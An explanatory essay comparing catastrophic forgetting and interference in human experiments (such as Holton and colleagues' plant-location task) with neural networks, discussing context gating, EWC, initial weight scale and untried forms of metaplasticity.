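Every trial included a picture of the garden, so people always knew which task they were doing. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* uses this cue to explain the results. Its model network learns to switch units on and off according to the task, which prevents forgetting between blocks. The task signal also fades slowly, so when tasks alternate, some of the previous task's signal remains and the network mixes the two tasks.

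People do suffer interference when two tasks are similar. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues taught 305 adults where six imaginary plants grew on a circular planet in summer and in winter. A fixed rule linked the two seasons, for example that the winter location was always 120° clockwise from the summer one. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared, with no announcement that the task had changed. The rule stayed the same for some people, shifted by 30° for others, and shifted by 180° for the rest. Finally, everyone returned to the original plants, with no feedback on winter locations.

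People whose rule shifted by 30° learned the second task faster than those whose rule shifted by 180°, but were also more likely to apply the new rule to the old plants. Of the 80 people in the 30° group who learned the second task, 47.5% did so. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found interference between partly similar tasks in both people and networks.

Holton and colleagues trained a simple network on each participant's sequence of trials. The networks completely lost the old rule after a 30° shift but kept it after a 180° shift. This happened because their hidden layers reused the same pattern of activity for similar tasks, so learning the second task overwrote the first. For very different tasks, the hidden layers formed a new pattern at right angles to the old one, so changes to one did not affect the other.

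The human result is less catastrophic than it sounds. A rule that is wrong by 30° still puts a plant fairly near its true location, whereas the network trained on split-MNIST got eight of the ten digits entirely wrong. Some people may also have reasonably inferred that the rule had changed for every plant, rather than forgotten the old rule. The experiment lasted about 35 minutes, which was too short for sleep or slower forms of consolidation to help.

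Together, the two studies suggest that people are best protected from forgetting when tasks differ clearly and a cue indicates which one applies. This protection is much narrower than a full solution to catastrophic forgetting.

### When equal scores hide different mechanisms

Holton and colleagues also compared the people who switched to the new rule with those who returned to the old one. They found that they could imitate the two groups by changing the size of a network's initial weights. With small initial weights, training reshapes the hidden layer around the structure of the task. With large ones, the network mostly keeps its original random responses and learns each item more separately. On their accuracy scale, 100% means an exact location and 50% is what guessing would score:

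| Measure | People who switched rule | People who kept old rule | Small initial weights | Large initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when new plants appeared | −6 points | −21 points | −17 points | −43 points |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter location they never saw | 81% | 69% | 94% | 59% |
| Accuracy on memorised summer locations | 60% | 67% | 65% | 69% |

People who avoided interference were worse at applying a rule to new cases but better at remembering individual plants. They were also better at recalling whether a plant had appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (90% versus 76%).

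Both kinds of network learned both tasks almost perfectly, so their final training scores did not show that they stored the tasks differently. The difference appeared only in the retest and with the withheld plant. Even in a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6. If the first weight then drops by 1, the output falls by half in the first case and to zero in the second.

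The researchers then tried EWC, replay and networks with separate modules. None reproduced the full behaviour of the people who kept the old rule. A comparison of forgetting alone would have missed this because it would not have measured generalisation.

Matching several measures is better evidence than matching one score, but it doesn't identify a mechanism. Holton and colleagues point out that nothing in the brain corresponds directly to the size of a network's initial weights, and they had no recordings of brain activity. They also suggest that consolidation and replay may work too slowly to matter in an experiment this short, so the poor match with EWC does not rule out a similar process in the brain.

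Interfering with the proposed mechanism would reveal more than comparing scores. If the brain protects synapses the way EWC does, blocking that protection in mice after they learn one task should make them forget more of it when they learn a second. It should not affect how well they learned the first task, or how well they remember it if no second task follows. A network with EWC switched off shows this pattern. If the mice did not, their resemblance to the network would be superficial, even if their scores were similar.

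### Learning after release

Animals learn while they act, but developers of large language models usually train the weights first and then hold them fixed while people use the model. Within a conversation, the model can draw on earlier text, and some systems, such as the customer service assistant that Gu and colleagues studied, also search stored records. Lasting changes to the weights normally come with a new version.

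A model's weights are fixed while it is in use, so it cannot suffer catastrophic forgetting or lose plasticity then, and the methods borrowed from neuroscience serve no purpose. They could matter during development, when a model learns first from general text, then from safety training, and perhaps later from a customer's own data. Experiments by Alssum and colleagues show how easily training on a customer's data can undo safety training.

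Developers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to know whether any leading model uses EWC, adjustable plasticity or unit resets. Weight decay is routine, but engineers adopted it for its effect on training, not as a model of forgetting. The published tests of resets and EWC in language models involve research models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so success in those tests is not evidence that the methods work at the largest scale. Their apparent absence from commercial models is not evidence of failure either, because a company that still has its old data may find it easier to retrain on a mixture of old and new. An animal has no stored data to return to except what its own memory can replay.

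### Untried forms of metaplasticity

Jedlicka and colleagues are more optimistic about these differences. They argue that network models have so far used only some of the brain's forms of metaplasticity, and that a richer set of rules might help, especially for agents that learn while moving through an environment. They also note that metaplasticity often works better when combined with other strategies, as it did with gating.

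Real synapses can regulate strengthening and weakening separately, change the plasticity of their neighbours, and keep a weak change if a strong event follows it. Most rules tested in deep networks do none of these things, so there is plenty left to try. For example, a rule like synaptic tagging might let an exploring agent keep what it learned just before an unexpected reward, even if it had seemed unimportant at the time.

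No number of failures can refute this argument, because every model leaves out some biological detail. More detailed rules also have more settings to tune, which can improve scores for reasons unrelated to biology. To test the argument fairly, researchers would add one feature at a time, predict in advance which tasks it should help with, and compare the rule with an equally complex one that scrambles the feature. For the exploring agent, the control could stabilise the same number of changes after each unexpected reward, but choose them at random from the agent's whole past instead of from recent changes.
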